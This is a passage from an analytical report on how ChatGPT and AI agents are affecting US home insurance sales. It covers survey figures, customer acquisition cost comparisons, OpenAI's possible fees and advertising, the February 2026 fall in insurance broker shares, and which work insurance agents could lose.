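In the Big "I" survey, 87% of respondents said a dedicated human insurance agent was still important. The trade body's members earn their living from that preference, so it has reason to publicise the result. But the same respondents named comparing quotes as one of the tasks where AI helps most, and ChatGPT is taking on that part of an agent's work.

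JD Power's *Insurance Websites and Apps Miss Opportunities to Build Customer Engagement* (2026) put the share of new car and home policies bought digitally at 47%. In the same study, only 11% of shoppers had used a chatbot or virtual assistant on an insurer's website, a figure that doesn't count the use of ChatGPT. The study drew on 11,553 evaluations from January to March.

Cars probably account for much of the 47%. Meyer Shields, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, told the Casualty Actuarial Society that insurers sell perhaps 7% or 8% of home policies directly to consumers. His figure is narrower than the 47%, since a homeowner can also buy online from an insurance agent or a marketplace. Still, it suggests that selling home insurance directly, as Kin does, remains unusual in the United States.

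JD Power found that 42% of the people who used AI to shop for a policy bought one as a result, but many people who shop for insurance buy it anyway. In the second quarter of 2026, 7.1% of home insurance customers were shopping and 2.5% switched, or about 35 switchers for every 100 shoppers (JD Power, 2026). The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they make a large effect from AI unlikely. The 42% also includes people who used an insurer's own AI tool, and it doesn't mean that anyone bought a policy inside a chatbot.

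Most people who research coverage with AI consider its advice but don't follow it completely. In JD Power's early results, 19% followed the guidance exactly, 49% followed some of it, 26% considered it and decided differently, and 6% didn't trust or use it. Even so, 37% changed their policy. A wrong answer from ChatGPT about hurricane deductibles could therefore matter to an insurer even if the customer never asks ChatGPT for a quote.

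Buyers may gain most from seeing more prices side by side. Only a third of the shoppers in JD Power's website study saw a tool comparing the insurer's prices with other brands'. Of those who saw price comparisons, 39% were likely to consider buying, compared with 21% of those who saw none. An AI agent could build such a comparison from sites that don't offer one, though the order in which it finds the quotes may still affect which one it chooses.

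### Sales so far

Deloitte described insurers' and marketplaces' results in ChatGPT as "presence rather than performance". It said companies had gained a place in the chatbot and some early data on what customers want, but the economics of selling insurance hadn't changed much. It also found the apps still too clunky to draw people away from comparison sites. Deloitte recommends rebuilding insurers' systems so that AI agents can call them directly, which is work that consultancies like Deloitte sell. But its description of the apps fits what app makers were reporting in the spring.

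Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT had more than 300 apps, but they were hard to find and their makers had limited what the apps could do. That month Raphaël Vullierme, co-founder of Waniwani, which built Tuio's app, told the Casualty Actuarial Society that ChatGPT's system for suggesting apps was "not working very well".

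Kin, Liberty Mutual and Plymouth Rock don't appear to have published any figures for policies sold through ChatGPT, so Insurify's growth figures remain the best evidence from an insurance seller. *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026) reports that advertisements in ChatGPT brought in slightly more than 1% of the finance comparison company's finance conversions by late November. That is a real contribution from an advertising system less than a year old, but it comes from paid advertisements, not from an AI agent that found the company on its own.

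Kin could publish a better measure without revealing its total sales. It would need to report how many quotes came through WebMCP, how many of them led to a policy and how many of those policies customers kept for a year. The last number matters because an insurer can lose money on a customer who leaves after a few months.

### What a home insurance customer costs

An insurer that sells through independent agents pays them a commission, often around 10% to 15% of a home premium, and usually pays it again at each renewal. An insurer that sells directly avoids most of that cost but spends more on advertising, its website and its own sales staff. Kin sells directly, so a customer who arrives through ChatGPT mainly saves it money on advertising.

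The table shows the cost of winning one customer who pays $2,000 a year and stays for five years. The rates are assumptions, not Kin's figures.

| How the customer arrives | Assumption | Cost in the first year | Cost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through an independent insurance agent | 12% commission every year | $240 | $1,200 |
| By clicking an advertisement | $5 a click, and one click in 50 leads to a sale | $250 | $250 |
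| Through ChatGPT, with no fee | No payment to the AI company | $0 | $0 |
| Through ChatGPT, with a one-off fee | 4% of the first premium | $80 | $80 |
| Through ChatGPT, with a repeating fee | 10% of every premium | $200 | $1,000 |

If ChatGPT charges nothing, an insurer that would otherwise have paid commission saves $1,200, and one that sells directly and would have advertised saves $250. With a recurring 10% fee, the first insurer would still be $200 better off, but the second would be $750 worse off than if it had advertised. A company like Kin therefore gains from free access to ChatGPT, but has more reason than its rivals to worry about what OpenAI might charge later.

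These savings apply only to customers the insurer would otherwise have paid to reach. If half the customers who come through ChatGPT would have gone directly to Kin's website anyway, an $80 fee on every sale works out to $160 for each customer ChatGPT added.

Extra quotes could also reduce the savings. If an insurer pays $3 for property data each time it prices a house, and one quote in 20 leads to a sale, the data costs $60 per customer. If AI agents request so many quotes that only one in 100 leads to a sale, the data costs $300 per customer, more than the advertisement in the table. Vullierme says some businesses already use AI agents that automatically look for new quotes at renewal, and that this could lower the share of quotes that turn into policies.

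The same habit would make customers leave sooner. If an insurer spends $250 on advertising to win a customer, that costs $50 a year if the customer stays for five years and $125 a year if they leave after two. Shields expects AI to reduce retention, but gradually.

It is uncertain how much of any saving would reach homeowners. An insurer with filed rates can't simply take $240 off the premium of someone who arrives through ChatGPT. It could file lower rates for everyone once its selling costs fall, and Shields thinks competition will push insurers to pass on part of their savings from AI. Deloitte is less optimistic and expects selling costs to shift to new AI intermediaries and eventually back to consumers.

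### What OpenAI charges

None of the reports on Kin's launch mentions a payment to OpenAI, and OpenAI has no checkout on Kin's website where it could take a share.

OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* recommends that plugins send customers to the seller's own site to pay, and it lists no commission on those sales. It also limits current approval to plugins that sell physical goods. That would help explain why Liberty Mutual's customers leave ChatGPT to buy.

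On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called dots, pay with a user's card. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases "to start". The wording leaves room for a fee later.

OpenAI's reported plan to charge Shopify merchants 4% on ChatGPT sales gives an idea of what a fee on insurance sales might look like. InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* compared the proposed charge with Amazon's referral fees of 8% to 15%. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* noted that it came on top of Shopify's 2.9% payment processing fee. On a $2,000 premium, a 4% fee would be $80. Amazon's rates would come to between $160 and $300, about what an insurance agent earns in a year from the same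 policy.

Limits on referral fees in states such as Florida would make it awkward for OpenAI to charge a percentage fee on insurance. It could more easily earn money from insurers by selling them advertising. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000.

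Osmundson (2026) reported in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* that a click cost between $3 and $22 in September. If one click in 50 led to a home insurance sale, an insurer would pay $150 to $1,100 per customer. Rijo (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as Google, but one known advertiser paid $1.72. Insurers may get a better return than those shops because a customer can pay premiums for years. But if ads on ChatGPT cost insurers more than they earn, insurers will value unpaid routes such as WebMCP even more.

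### The February fall in insurance shares

Investors reacted to ChatGPT's insurance apps long before there were sales to judge. On 9 February the S&P 500 Insurance index fell 3.9%, its biggest drop since October, while the wider American market rose. Shares in insurance brokers, which help clients choose and buy coverage, fell much further. WTW lost 12%, its worst day since November 2008, according to Hughes (2026), in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*. An index of six American brokers kept by MarshBerry, a firm that advises brokers, fell 8.9%. Robinson (2026), in *The February 9 Fallacy*, estimated that brokers lost more than $20 billion in market value in total.

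The usual explanation is that Insurify's car insurance app and OpenAI's approval of Tuio made investors fear that customers would stop using brokers. Insurify told Bloomberg that its app had gone live on 3 February, six days before the fall, so investors were probably reacting to the announcement rather than the launch.

Another possible cause was Anthropic's release, on the Friday before, of plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work. Johnson (2026), in *AI Fear and Insurance Stocks*, attributed part of the fall to worries that the plugins would replace some of the brokers' consulting and risk placement work. Matthew Palazola, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, mentioned both Insurify and Anthropic. The two pieces of news came within a few days of each other, so share prices alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

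A threat to home and car insurance also doesn't easily explain why the big brokers' shares fell, because they mostly serve businesses, whose policies involve more negotiation. In March, Arthur J. Gallagher identified about $200 million of the premiums it handles as more exposed to AI. That works out at around 1% of its revenue, according to Tracy Dolin-Benguigui of Wolfe Research. Yet Gallagher's shares had dropped 17.9% in the week of the announcement, the most of the five large brokers that Ross (2026) followed for S&P Global. Gallagher had an interest in reassuring investors, but a fall of that size would be hard to justify even if its exposure were several times larger.

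Several analysts thought the market had overreacted. Cindy Chen of the research firm CreditSights said Insurify's app sold to individual drivers, while the leading brokers' clients needed custom solutions. Ross Broadfoot of RBC Capital Markets said British shoppers had long been able to compare prices they could act on, so the app mainly changed the American market. Chen's colleague Josh Esterov was more cautious about the future, saying that AI would only get better.

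On 17 April, shares in all six brokers that the Casualty Actuarial Society tracked were still below their 6 February price, although the S&P 500 had gained 2.8%. Some of the decline may have been unrelated to AI. Dolin-Benguigui believed insurance prices were entering a soft period, and lower premiums mean lower commissions.

Brokers kept growing in the meantime. WTW's risk and broking division grew 5% in the third quarter, excluding acquisitions and currency effects (Rosanes, 2026, *WTW’s broking arm recovers to 5% organic growth after Q1 stumble*). In October the investment bank TD Cowen expected brokers to keep growing at a mid-single-digit rate despite fears about AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Brokers favored as P&C pricing splits along property-casualty lines*). This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT took much business from large brokers in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about local agents who mostly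 sell home and car policies.

### Which work insurance agents could lose

Insurance agents are most at risk when the customer has an ordinary house that many carriers would insure. The owner wants a few prices and perhaps an explanation of the deductible, and ChatGPT can increasingly supply both. When Plymouth Rock launched its app, Recamara argued that "let me help you compare your options" would lose much of its value as a sales pitch for such homes. Vullierme, whose company sells technology that would make buying easier in this way, goes further and argues that AI is removing the two obstacles that have protected people who sell insurance, which are the effort of giving all the necessary details and the difficulty of comparing policies.

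Shields is sceptical because he has heard similar predictions for about 30 years. He still counts only three main companies selling car insurance directly, and home insurance has moved online even more slowly. The weakness in his argument is that earlier websites made customers fill in a new form for every insurer, whereas an AI agent can do that for them.

Any loss of income for insurance agents would probably be slow at first, because they earn commission on renewals. A hypothetical agent with 500 home clients who each bring in $240 a year earns $120,000 a year from them. If ChatGPT caused a net loss of 25 clients a year, the agent's annual income would be $6,000 lower after the first year and $30,000 lower after the fifth. A clear trend might not appear in the agent's accounts for years, although share prices can react to the prospect of lost income in a day.

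Insurance agents are in a stronger position when the house or the owner's situation is unusual. A chatbot may not ask about a workshop in the garage or a relative's jewellery, and a standard quote form may have no field for either. Recamara also lists local knowledge, help with claims and the ability to combine several policies as reasons to keep an agent. The Big "I" survey supports the point about claims, since few people would rely on AI alone after a major loss. But Kin's customers already buy without an independent agent and take their claims directly to Kin.

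In disaster-prone areas, shopping through ChatGPT may or may not reduce the need for insurance agents. Where only two or three carriers will insure an old house near the coast, the owner's main problem is finding one that will accept it. An experienced agent may know which carrier to try, and Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer of last resort, sells through licensed agents. But ChatGPT could get a price from Kin in these areas without an independent agent's help. If Kin declined the house, the owner would probably need an agent after all.

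Employment figures don't yet show how AI agents will affect insurance sales jobs. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than half a million insurance sales agents in 2024 and projected growth of about 4% by 2034, but it made that projection before any insurer offered quotes in ChatGPT. No published study appears to separate the effect of AI agents from that of ordinary online sales.

At Marsh, the largest insurance broker, AI seems to be affecting office staff before salespeople. Sellers (2026), in *Marsh looking to cut even more costs*, reported in October that Marsh was reducing middle- and back-office jobs through attrition and planned to spend the savings on hiring more salespeople. Marsh mainly serves businesses, but a local insurance agency has similar paperwork. The agency's owner might use AI to prepare applications and use the extra time to work with clients. In the Big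 "I" survey, 61% of consumers said they would be more likely to choose an agent who used AI and other modern technology.
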